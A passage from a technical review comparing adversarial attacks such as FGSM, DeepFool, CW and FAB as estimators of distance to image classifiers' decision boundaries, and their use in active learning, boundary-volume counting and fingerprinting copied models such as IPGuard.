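On larger networks, the best available reference is the shortest distance that any attack has found. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared FGSM, DeepFool and CW with their own Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. They used 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. Their scores are medians of the squared L2 distance per pixel, so a score four times as large means a distance twice as long. The table shows the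 square roots of the scores, each divided by the smallest in its column.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, searched | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| DeepFool | 1.4 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CW | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

FGSM's distances are two to four times as long as the best ones. Overshooting the boundary can't be the reason, because the radius was the smallest that worked for each image. A Gaussian gradient would account for a factor of only 1.25, so the rest must come from curvature or from gradients concentrated on few pixels. The gap is far smaller than the factor of 25 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported on GoogLeNet. The networks differ, but this fits the suspicion that overshooting caused most of the GoogLeNet gap.

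CW's ranking is more surprising, because it uses the most computation of the three gradient attacks, yet DeepFool beat it on four of the five networks. CW ran at its default settings and evidently either stopped too early or got stuck in poor local minima. When Croce and Hein ran it with 40 rounds of search over the constant c and 10,000 iterations, it beat DeepFool on all six networks they tried.

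Their own attack, FAB ("fast adaptive boundary"), modifies DeepFool to fix a weakness. DeepFool projects the point repeatedly without pulling it back towards the original image, so the point tends to move farther than necessary. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the linear approximation of the boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. When the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, so it can find a series of ever closer adversarial examples. The table gives the mean L2 distances over the images on which each attack succeeded.

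| Model | DeepFool | CW | FAB | DeepFool ÷ FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity PGD | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 PGD | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity PGD | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 PGD | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

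CW and FAB give results within a few per cent of each other on five of the six models, but their results differ greatly on the MNIST model trained against L-infinity PGD. With 100 restarts, FAB took 12,093 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3,691 for CW. With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds and its results were nearly as good.

The largest comparison is the AttackBench study, in which Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward together, and added a search over the radius for attacks such as FGSM and PGD. Their score comes from areas under accuracy curves, but it can be rewritten in terms of distances. Let d* be the shortest distance that any implementation found for an image, and let R be the largest d* in the test set. Count any distance above R, and any failure, as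 R. Then

score = average of (R − d) ÷ average of (R − d*),

taken over the images that the model labels correctly to begin with. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%. Failures lower the score instead of dropping out of the average, which avoids the problem with the two images above. The score is not a ratio of distances, however. If the best distances average a fifth of R, an attack that scores 67% has an average distance about 2.3 times as long as the best.

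The next table shows the L2 scores, in per cent, on five CIFAR-10 models, using whichever library's version of each attack did best.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarially trained, first model | Adversarially trained, second model | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 96 | 60 | 95 | 96 | 79 |
| PGD, searched | 96 | 69 | 87 | 95 | 80 |
| DeepFool | 67 | 58 | 27 | 50 | 1 |
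| FGSM, searched | 46 | 46 | 26 | 36 | 39 |

Although PGD belongs to the other family of attacks, it works as well as CW here after a search over its radius. DeepFool scored 1% on the last model even though one library's version changed the label of every image. Its perturbations were so long that they gave almost no information about the margin.

The library mattered about as much as the attack. On the undefended model, CW scored 96% in one library and 65% in another, and DeepFool scored 67% or 48%, depending on the library. The cap on passes also limited CW to fewer steps than usual. So a report that margins were measured with CW is incomplete unless it also gives the implementation and its settings.

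The ranking of attacks also depends on the norm. Averaged over the five models, FGSM scored about 38% in L2 and 63% in L-infinity, while a DeepFool implementation that ran in both norms scored 41% and 47%. For L-infinity distances, FGSM's single sign step, with its size found by search, did better than DeepFool's repeated projections. This is consistent with the linear case, where a sign step reaches the boundary at the minimum L-infinity distance.

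### When a biased distance still gives the right order

Many uses of the margin need only an order, such as which of two models has the larger margin or which images lie closest to the boundary. If an attack overestimates every distance by a third, the order is unaffected. Suppose that two inputs have margins m₁ < m₂, and the attack has excesses e₁ and e₂ on them. It puts them in the right order as long as

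e₁ / e₂ < m₂ / m₁.

If the excess never exceeds E, the attack can swap the order of two inputs only if their margins are within a factor of E of each other.

Searched FGSM can reverse the order of two inputs' distances to the boundary. It returns 1.01 times the L2 margin at an input where the gradient is (3, 4), and 1.40 times the margin where the gradient is (1, 0.01). If the first input has a margin of 4 and the second a margin of 3, FGSM returns 4.04 and 4.20, so the nearer input appears to be farther away. DeepFool would return the correct margin for both, since both boundaries are flat.

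DeepFool and FAB put the three CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's table in the same order, and DeepFool's distances are about 1.3 times FAB's on all three. Carlini and colleagues give a clearer example because they know the true minimum distances. On the 35 cases that finished on both networks, PGD training raised the average minimum by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165, and the average distance found by CW by a factor of 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18. CW's distances were off by about 12% on each network, so the error almost cancelled when the networks were compared.

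On MNIST, the bias is uneven enough to change which model appears more robust. DeepFool measures much larger L2 margins for the model trained against L-infinity PGD than for the one trained against L2 PGD (4.95 against 3.10), while FAB measures margins half as large for the L-infinity model as for the L2 model (1.12 against 2.24). Croce and Hein also report each model's accuracy when an attacker may move each image by an L2 distance of up to 2. Under DeepFool, it is 91.6% for the L-infinity model and 79.0% for the L2 model, while under FAB it is 0.2% and 67.8%. CW orders the two models correctly at this distance, with 64.4% and 70.6%, but reverses the order at a distance of 2.5, with 53.8% and 46.4%.

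FAB's 67.8% is only an upper limit on the L2 model's accuracy, and an undiscovered attack might lower it. But CW, PGD and a fourth attack all came within three points of it, whereas on the L-infinity model the attacks' results ranged from 0.2% to 91.6%. An experimenter can check for this kind of disagreement by running two quite different attacks on a sample of images from each model and seeing whether the ratio of their distances is roughly constant across models. A ratio of 1.3 on one model and 4.4 on another would rule out comparing the models by the weaker attack.

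Researchers usually settle for DeepFool because it takes less compute. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a modified DeepFool instead of a more accurate constrained optimisation because it measures 550 models and includes margins inside the hidden layers, where the search space is far larger. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) describes CW as more precise but calls DeepFool a "reasonable proxy" for it. That paper uses DeepFool to train networks to have large margins, which is riskier than using it to rank finished networks. Training that rewards long DeepFool perturbations could in principle increase DeepFool's excess without changing the margin, and the MNIST model above shows that the excess can be very large. The paper supports its choice of proxy with a sensible check, an earlier finding that networks trained this way also resisted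 CW better.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning only requires ranking images by their distance to the decision boundary. A model starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly selects more for a person to label, so as to learn as much as possible from each label. Images near the boundary are natural candidates because a small shift of the boundary would change their predicted labels.

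Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, ran DeepFool on a random pool of unlabelled images and requested labels for those with the shortest L2 perturbations. They also considered Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which they thought were among the hardest to defend against and so the most informative about the margin. They chose DeepFool because it is fast, has no settings to tune, and finds the nearest class automatically.

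The DeepFool method worked well on small networks. After 1,000 labels on MNIST, a network called VGG8 reached 98.59% test accuracy, compared with 94.46% for randomly chosen images and 97.88% for core-set selection, which picks images that cover the dataset evenly. On Quick-Draw, a set of doodles, DeepFool reached 93.91%, random choice 89.94% and core-set selection 92.62%. Core-set selection did slightly better on a set of shoe and handbag photographs. However, it took 785 to 892 seconds to pick ten images from a pool of 800, compared with 127 seconds for DeepFool.

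Ducoffe and Precioso tried only DeepFool, so their results don't show whether CW or searched FGSM would have chosen better or worse images. They also added each selected image to the training set together with its adversarial copy, under the same label, so the DeepFool method trained on about twice as many images per label as core-set selection did. Some of the gain may therefore come from the copies rather than the ranking.

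One of their experiments suggests that the ranking can tolerate some error. They selected images using one network and trained a different one on them. VGG8 reached 97.80% on MNIST with images chosen using the smaller network LeNet5, less than with images chosen using VGG8 itself but far more than with random ones. Ranking by another network's boundary probably changes the order more than switching attacks would. But this tolerance has limits, because on Quick-Draw the images chosen using VGG8 were no better for training LeNet5 than random ones (89.23% against 89.42%).

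Choosing a batch of ten from a pool of 800 also doesn't require a very accurate ranking. Errors matter only if they move an image into or out of the batch, and by the inequality above, that can happen only if margins near the cut-off are within a factor of E of each other. The clustering that Carlini and colleagues found is a bigger worry. If an attack overestimates the margins of the same images every time, active learning will keep passing over them, however close to the boundary they are.

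### Counting points near the boundary

The distances can also go into a count. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko wanted to know how large the decision boundary is within a given region, on the theory that networks with smaller, simpler boundaries generalise better. They used a result of Hermann Weyl's from 1939. If S is the surface volume of a smooth boundary, then the set of points within a small distance ε of it has a volume of approximately

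V(ε) ≈ 2εS.

V is much easier to estimate than S. To estimate it, they drew 100,000 random points from a region, ran FGSM on each, and calculated the share of points for which the attack found a different label within ε. They did this for three regions: the whole space of possible images, small cubes around training images, and small cubes around boundary points found by bisecting the lines between training images of different classes.

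The measured distances are upper bounds, but the measured volume of the boundary is a lower bound, because a weak attack undercounts the points near it. If FGSM misses an adversarial example within ε of a point, that point isn't counted, and the boundary appears smaller than it is.

Burfitt and colleagues chose FGSM because they had many points to attack, and argued that its inaccuracy would matter little over such short distances. Their values of ε were between 0.0003 and 0.003 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, less than one grey level of an ordinary image. A network is close to linear over that range, especially if it uses rectified linear units, which make it piecewise linear. FGSM is an L-infinity attack, but their formula uses L2 distances. To justify combining them, they proved that the two distances have an almost fixed ratio for a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, so changing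 the norm would rescale all the volumes equally. This is the Gaussian case of the excess factor from the previous section. But the gradients of trained networks are not random, and the ratio will differ between two networks if one network's gradient is concentrated on fewer pixels than the other's.

The main experiments varied dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest at or near the setting with the best test accuracy. For fully connected networks, the pattern depended on the dataset and the optimiser. Because these results compare networks, an undercount by the same fraction everywhere would not affect them. Ten MNIST networks kept the same order across a range of values of ε,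 which is some evidence that the order does not depend on the radius. It could still depend on the attack, because all the measurements used FGSM. Repeating the measurements with PGD on a few thousand of the points would have tested this with little computation.

FGSM became much less effective away from the training data in networks trained long past their best test loss, because many points far from the boundary had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack for such regions, and they left the whole-space volumes out of their main results because of noise. The problem probably affects measurements of long distances more than counts of points within 0.003 of the boundary. A point that close should have nearly tied logits, and so a usable gradient, unless the scores change extremely steeply. If FGSM fails on a point far from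 the boundary, the count is still correct, because that point shouldn't be included.

### Distances from the adversarial example itself

All of these measurements start from an ordinary image or a random point. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) also started from adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they followed 1,000 random orthogonal directions from each point and recorded the distance at which the label changed and the class it changed to. They did this for ordinary images, CW examples with zero confidence and FGSM examples with a fixed radius.

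From a CW example, a small step in almost any direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, only about half of the directions would lead back, so the original class's region must curve around the CW example. FGSM examples were farther from the boundary in most directions and had more varied neighbouring classes, much as ordinary images do.

This affected a defence that classifies an image by majority vote over 100 random points in a small cube around it. The vote gave the correct label for 95% of CW examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, but for only 16% of FGSM examples on each dataset. He et al. also trained small networks, one for each attack, to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images by their surroundings alone. On CIFAR-10, the CW detector missed 3.2% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 5.3% of ordinary images, while the FGSM detector missed 32.9%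 and wrongly flagged 20.0%. The FGSM detector had fewer successful examples to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

The contrast between FGSM and CW examples is most likely due to how far they lie past the boundary. The FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10 were nearly ten times as long as the CW ones, and no later step moved the examples back to the boundary. He and colleagues also modified CW so that 20 slightly shifted copies of the image all had to receive a wrong label, which forces the example deeper into the other class. The perturbations were only about 40% longer on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under the majority vote fell from 71% to 5%, and the neighbouring classes came to resemble those around FGSM examples. Changing the objective of one attack therefore produced much of the contrast between the two attacks. They did not move the FGSM examples back towards the boundary and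 repeat the measurement, which would have shown how much of the contrast remains at equal depth.

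## Identifying a copied model: the IPGuard comparison

A company that suspects a rival of running a stolen copy of its classifier can usually only submit inputs and read the returned labels. The thief may also have altered the copy. The owner can train a watermark, an odd response, into the model beforehand, but this can reduce accuracy and can't be used on a model that is already finished. A fingerprint needs no change to the model. The owner generates points near the model's decision boundary and stores them with the model's labels. Later, the owner submits the points to the suspect model and measures the matching rate, the share of points for which it returns the stored label. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, the owner treats the suspect model as a probable copy and looks for further evidence.

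The method relies on separately trained networks having different boundaries, even when they agree on most ordinary images. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) credits IPGuard with starting this line of work. According to *FBI* (2022), the fingerprinting papers that followed IPGuard all used adversarial examples, usually made with a precise attack such as CW. But Cao and colleagues had already compared several ways of making the points, and their results showed that CW's precision was unnecessary.

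### Scoring a fingerprint

Cao and colleagues judge a fingerprint by its robustness, the share of modified copies that it flags, and its uniqueness, the share of unrelated models that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold t. Raising t lowers the robustness R(t) and raises the uniqueness U(t). Their combined score, ARUC (area under the robustness-uniqueness curves), takes the worse of the two at each threshold and averages over all thresholds:

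ARUC = ∫₀¹ min( R(t), U(t) ) dt.

A more common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen unrelated model. AUC doesn't depend on how large the difference is. If every copy matches on 10% of the points and every unrelated model on 5%, AUC is 1 but ARUC is 0.05. An owner who has to set a threshold before seeing the suspect model needs a wider gap, and ARUC increases with the gap.

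ARUC can also show where a fingerprint fails. A copy counts as recognised at every threshold up to its matching rate, so the area under R is the average matching rate of the copies. The area under U is one minus the average matching rate of the unrelated models. ARUC can't exceed either area.

### An attack without a distance term

IPGuard finds each point by minimising

ReLU( fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) + k ) + ReLU( maxₜ≠ᵢ,ⱼ fₜ(x) − fᵢ(x) ),

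where i is the label of the starting input, j is a target label, and ReLU(s) is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. The first term reaches zero when the logit of j leads that of i by k. The second reaches zero when no third class is ahead of i. A finished probe therefore has j in first place and i in second, at least k logits behind, so the owner knows which stretch of boundary it belongs to.

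The first term is almost the same as the one in Carlini and Wagner's attack, with k corresponding to their confidence κ. IPGuard leaves out the penalty on the length of the perturbation, so it doesn't need the constant c or a search for its best value. Its optimiser, Adam, stops as soon as the objective is zero. Cao and colleagues allowed 1,000 iterations, and every run finished in fewer.

The setting k controls depth, as κ does for CW. Raising it makes a fingerprint more robust but less unique.

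### The comparison

Cao and colleagues generated 100 points per fingerprint for one target classifier on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They made 10 to 15 copies of each target by fine-tuning it, retraining it, or pruning it (removing weights or whole filters and then retraining). They kept pruned copies only if accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained 80 unrelated models, of which 50 had the target's architecture but different starting weights and 30 were random forests or one of two other kinds of network. The unrelated ImageNet models were 10 public networks with other architectures.

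The IPGuard paper compares its method with FGSM, iterative FGSM, CW in the L2 norm, and random points from the space of possible images. It does not include DeepFool or a version of PGD that continues to the edge of its radius. The table gives each method's best ARUC over the settings tested and the time it took to generate the 100 ImageNet points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Seconds (ImageNet) |
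|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | under 1 |
| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 12 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 48 |
| CW | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 121,956 |
| IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7,634 |

Swapping FGSM for CW raised the score by between 0.32 and 0.46, so the choice of attack mattered a lot. FGSM's lower scores are probably not due to bad settings, because they are the best it achieved on the suspect models used for the comparison. Cao and colleagues also tried using more points, up to 10,000, but found negligible improvement for FGSM, iterative FGSM and IPGuard.

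The size of the perturbation mattered far less. On CIFAR-100, the average L2 length was 0.64 for CW and 1.29 for IPGuard, and both scored 1.00. IPGuard's perturbations may be longer partly because they go farther past the boundary, since each method ran at its own best setting, and partly because they take a less direct route.

CW took about 34 hours to generate the ImageNet points, and IPGuard took about two. CW took 16 times as long as IPGuard on ImageNet, 123 times as long on CIFAR-100 and 529 times as long on CIFAR-10. These ratios depend on how CW is run. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fixed c in advance for each model and dataset and processed many images at once. Their CW stage took about 17 minutes for a CIFAR-sized network, though on different hardware and with a different number of images.

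### How FGSM and iterative FGSM fail

FGSM and iterative FGSM have similar scores on CIFAR-10, but for almost opposite reasons. The table shows matching rates for some of the suspect models. Where there were several models of one kind, it shows only the highest rate.

| CIFAR-10 suspect | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | CW | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
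| Copy, all layers retrained | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy, 4 of every 16 filters removed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy, 7 of every 16 filters removed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Highest of 50 unrelated networks, same architecture | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Highest of 10 unrelated VGG16 networks | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Even heavily pruned copies give most of FGSM's points the stored label, but unrelated models often do too. One unrelated VGG16 network matched on 78% of the points, while the worst-matching copy matched on 74%, so no threshold separates all the copies from all the unrelated models. Unrelated models almost never match iterative FGSM's points, but neither do the more heavily pruned copies. A threshold between 3% and 9% would still separate the two groups, but a copy that had changed slightly more could fall below it. The range of thresholds that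 separate the groups is much wider for CW (63 percentage points) and IPGuard (62).

The two upper limits on ARUC confirm this. For iterative FGSM, the copies' average matching rate is 0.60 and the ARUC is 0.59, so almost all of the loss is in robustness. For FGSM, the average matching rate is 0.84 and the ARUC is 0.63, and unrelated models that match account for the difference of about 0.2.

Some of those matches may have nothing to do with the boundary. FGSM doesn't check whether it has changed the label, and any accurate classifier would probably match a point that still has its original label. Cao and colleagues do not say how many of the FGSM points crossed the boundary. The spread among the fifty networks is also strange, since they differ only in their starting weights yet match on anything from 6 to 66 points. If the points matched or failed to match independently, similar networks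 should have similar match rates. Perhaps many of the points have the same label and a network processes them similarly, so it matches most of them or hardly any.

FGSM failed differently on ImageNet. Only one of the ten unrelated networks matched on more than 2% of FGSM's points, but the copy with all its layers fine-tuned matched on just 13%, and the two most heavily pruned copies on 1% and 0%. FGSM's points are therefore not always too deep, since a fixed radius does not control their depth.

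### Whether depth explains the scores

The two-dimensional classifier from the first section shows how differently the stopping rules control depth. Its score is g = 3a + 4b − 5, and moving one unit straight towards the boundary lowers the score by 5. The table gives the depth of the probe from three starting inputs. Iterative FGSM moves each coordinate by 0.1 per step and stops when the label changes.

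| Start | Score at start | FGSM, ε = 4 | Iterative FGSM | IPGuard, k = 8 | CW, κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (3, 4) | 20 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (6, 8) | 45 | does not cross | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

FGSM ends far past the decision boundary when it starts from the input nearest to it, but never reaches the boundary from the farthest input. Iterative FGSM always ends just past the boundary. IPGuard and CW end at the chosen depth past the boundary from every starting input.

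The published results fit this pattern. As k increased, ARUC rose and then fell for both CW and IPGuard, except on ImageNet, where IPGuard's had not begun to fall by k = 200. The same attack can therefore give good or bad fingerprints depending on its depth setting. Iterative FGSM has no such setting. Cao and colleagues explain that raising its ε stopped making a difference because their version ends as soon as it finds an adversarial example. Each step was 1/255 of the pixel range, or about 0.22 in L2 for a CIFAR image if every coordinate moves, so the probes should lie less than one step past the boundary.

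IPGuard may be closer to iterative FGSM than its objective suggests. It uses Adam, which divides each coordinate's update by the recent size of its gradient. If the gradient is constant, every coordinate moves by the same amount per step, as it does under FGSM. So in the example, IPGuard starts at (3, 4), moves along FGSM's diagonal and ends at (−1, 0), the point that FGSM reached with ε = 4. Gradients in a real network change along the way, and the two methods differ in their loss functions and in how they treat third classes. Still, much of the gap between 0.59 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10 could arise because IPGuard continues until the target class leads by k.

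Overfitting is another possible explanation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that adversarial examples from multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less than those from single-step attacks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) attributes this to iterative attacks overfitting to one network's parameters. That would explain why unrelated models match FGSM's points but not those of iterative FGSM. It doesn't so easily explain why modified copies stop matching too, since they keep most of the original network's parameters. CW and IPGuard also take many steps, yet the same copies match their points almost perfectly. Shallow depth would explain why neither the copies nor the unrelated models match iterative FGSM's points.

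But depth is probably not the only factor that affects transfer. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) concludes that multi-step perturbations usually transfer less than single-step ones, even when the single step is as long as all the small steps together. The multi-step points were probably at least as deep, because several small steps normally raise the loss more than one large step.

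In other experiments, adversarial examples transferred more often when an iterative attack ran for longer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that iterative FGSM, combined with simple methods for improving transfer, can easily make other models return a chosen label if it runs for long enough. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), an attack on the target's logit achieved this for 31.4% of images after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300, in the easiest of the settings tested. Such transfer makes unrelated models match a fingerprint, so fingerprints from an iterative attack that runs for too long could lose uniqueness, much as those from CW do when κ is too high.

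### Changing the depth and keeping the direction

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing depth alone. They run CW at zero confidence to find a point on the boundary, then stretch the perturbation by a factor s. If the original perturbation has length r, the stretched probe lies s·r from the starting input. It lies (s − 1)·r beyond the boundary if the boundary is flat and CW has found the nearest point on it.

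Their analysis sets a lower limit on s for robustness. Suppose that modifying a copy shifts each logit by at most q. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most 2q. If the gap grows by v per unit of distance past the boundary, the copy keeps the stored label provided that

(s − 1)·r > 2q/v.

In the example, r is 4 and v is 5. If the copy's logits can shift by up to 4, the depth must exceed 1.6 and the stretch s must exceed 1.4. A stretch of exactly 1.4 gives (−0.36, −0.48), the same point as CW with κ = 8.

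The upper limit, for uniqueness, involves the total distance. Suppose that an unrelated model favours the original label by at least m at the starting input, and that its logits change by at most L per unit of distance. Its lead can then shrink by at most 2L·s·r, so it keeps the original label, and fails to match, if

s·r < m/(2L).

A short perturbation therefore has some value after all. An attack that takes a longer route to the boundary uses up more of the permitted distance before it gains any depth. However, the limit is only a sufficient condition, because an unrelated model that changes its label beyond this distance still doesn't match unless it changes to the stored label. IPGuard's results suggest that the limit had plenty of slack on CIFAR-100.

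The worst-case limits proved too strict to use. When Yang and colleagues estimated m and L cautiously from a small set of reference models, there was no room between the two limits for any starting image. For CIFAR-10, they instead used median values, which gave 56 usable points and an AUC of 0.957. Looser values gave 1,158 points but lowered the AUC to 0.896. The method therefore lacks the guarantee that the inequalities seem to provide, though the analysis does explain why there should be a best depth.

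They also varied how they chose the stretch s. The worst results came from placing every point at its lower limit, or every point at its upper limit, without checking the other limit. Giving all the points the same gap between their top two probabilities did better, and choosing s separately for each point, midway between its limits as far as possible, did best. All the variants used the same CW directions, so the attack can't account for the differences. Depth isn't the only possible cause, though, because the better variants also discarded images that could not satisfy both limits.

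### Harder copies and other networks

IPGuard did much worse in tests published in March 2026. Yang and colleagues made 120 copies of a CIFAR-10 network and trained 120 unrelated models. IPGuard's AUC was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUC on Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 suspects would have been 1, since every copy matched the original more often than any unrelated model did. The new copies differed more from the original than Cao and colleagues' copies had. IPGuard still scored 0.999 on pruned copies, but 0.741 on fine-tuned ones, 0.616 after adversarial training and 0.559 on copies made by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of the old one.

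*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures on five image datasets. IPGuard's AUC ranged from 0.471 to 0.726 for one architecture and from 0.607 to 0.823 for another. It was 0.778 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than any Cao and colleagues fingerprinted. The two 2026 papers share all four authors, and each introduces a competitor to IPGuard, so they are not independent checks. A k that suited lightly modified copies may also have been too small for the copies in these papers. Still, the near-perfect ARUCs of 2021 clearly depended on mild modifications. Cao and colleagues did not test model extraction. The next section covers fingerprints designed to survive it and fingerprints made from ordinary images.

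Geng and colleagues choose points near where the regions of all the classes meet. At these points, one class leads slightly and the others share the remaining probability about equally. They varied the size of this lead on three networks, including the transformer, and a moderate value did best on all three. Their chosen settings correspond to a lead of about 1.4 logits with 10 classes and 2.5 with 100.

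The new position alone raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from IPGuard's 0.675 to 0.691, and IPGuard's score varied between runs by far more than that difference. Keeping only the points that best separated a set of known copies from known unrelated models raised the AUC to 0.748. Grouping the points in fives raised it to 0.812, and giving each group its own threshold raised it to 0.893. IPGuard uses no such reference models, so most of the gap seems to come from how the owner selects and scores the points, and relatively little from how an attack generates them.

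### An experiment that would settle it

The depth explanation is still an inference, because none of these studies changed the attack while holding depth fixed. An experimenter could do this by running FGSM, iterative FGSM, a targeted version of DeepFool, and CW from the same images towards the same target classes. They would bisect each probe back to the boundary between the original class and the target, then move it onward in its own direction until the target led by k logits. They would drop an image from all four sets if any attack failed on it, and compute ARUC on the remaining probes for a range of k.

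If depth explains the scores, the four curves should nearly coincide, and FGSM should come close to CW's 0.95 on CIFAR-10. If FGSM stayed well below CW at every k, the direction of the perturbation would matter too. DeepFool with its usual 2% overshoot is a further test. Although it finds much shorter perturbations than FGSM, it stops almost on the boundary, so it should fail to identify the modified copies, as iterative FGSM did.

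## Identifying a copied model: transferable examples and ordinary images

In model extraction, a thief copies a classifier without seeing its parameters by submitting inputs, recording the outputs and training a new network on them. The new network's decision boundary can differ from the original's far more than a fine-tuned or pruned copy's would. IPGuard did little better than chance on extracted copies in 2026.

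*FIT-Print* (2025) sorts fingerprinting methods that only query the suspect model into two types. The first type checks whether the suspect misclassifies adversarial examples made for the original model, and the second compares the two models' outputs in some other way. To detect models copied by extraction, some researchers have changed what the attack optimises, because examples from standard attacks do not distinguish copies from unrelated models. Other researchers have dropped attacks and query the suspect with ordinary images.

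### Adversarial examples that only copies share

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call an adversarial example conferrable if it transfers to networks derived from the original but not to independently trained ones. They expected such points to exist because a network trained on the original's answers should inherit many of its mistakes, while an independent network makes its own. For a point x, let C(x) be the share of extracted copies that give it the original's wrong label, and U(x) the share of unrelated networks that do. Then

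conferrability = C(x) · (1 − U(x)),

which is 1 only if every copy and no unrelated network gives that label.

Lukas and colleagues first tested whether standard attacks, run on the original model alone, already produced such points. They used iterative FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW, but not single-step FGSM. The images came from CINIC, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 100 classes of ImageNet, with the ImageNet images shrunk to the same size. The table gives the averages for each attack and for their own method.

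| Method | CINIC, unrelated networks fooled | CINIC, conferrability | ImageNet subset, unrelated networks fooled | ImageNet subset, conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| PGD | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| CW | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Conferrable method | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

CW and DeepFool scored low for different reasons. An average score can't exceed one minus the share of unrelated networks fooled, which limits CW to 0.14 on CINIC. CW scored 0.12, so nearly all of its shortfall from a perfect score came from fooling unrelated networks. DeepFool's points rarely fooled even the copies, which gave them the original's wrong label at most 7% of the time on either dataset. This upper bound is DeepFool's score plus the share of unrelated networks it fooled.

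Depth again seems to explain this contrast, since DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, while Lukas and colleagues ran CW at a confidence of 50. PGD and iterative FGSM are practically the same algorithm apart from PGD's random starts, yet on CINIC one fooled 11% of unrelated networks and the other 75%. This is probably because PGD ran in the L2 norm and iterative FGSM in the L-infinity norm, with the same numbers for the radius. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an L-infinity radius of 0.15 allows a perturbation of L2 length 8.3, about 55 times as long as an L2 radius of 0.15 allows. The table is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better suited to fingerprinting. CW's score also changes with the radius. At two other radii, Lukas and colleagues report scores of about 0.23 and 0.22 on CINIC, slightly above iterative FGSM's.

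Their own method also uses iterative FGSM but changes its objective. For CINIC, they trained 44 copies of the original and 28 unrelated networks and averaged the outputs of each group. They then ran the attack to raise the product of the copies' average probability for a wrong class and one minus the unrelated networks' average probability for that class. Without dropout, this overfitted badly. The points scored 1.00 on the networks used in the optimisation but only 0.24 on new ones, compared with 0.20 for plain iterative FGSM. Dropout, which randomly switched off half the units, raised the score on new networks to 0.47. The table has no row for plain iterative FGSM with dropout, so it doesn't show how much of this gain depended on the new objective.

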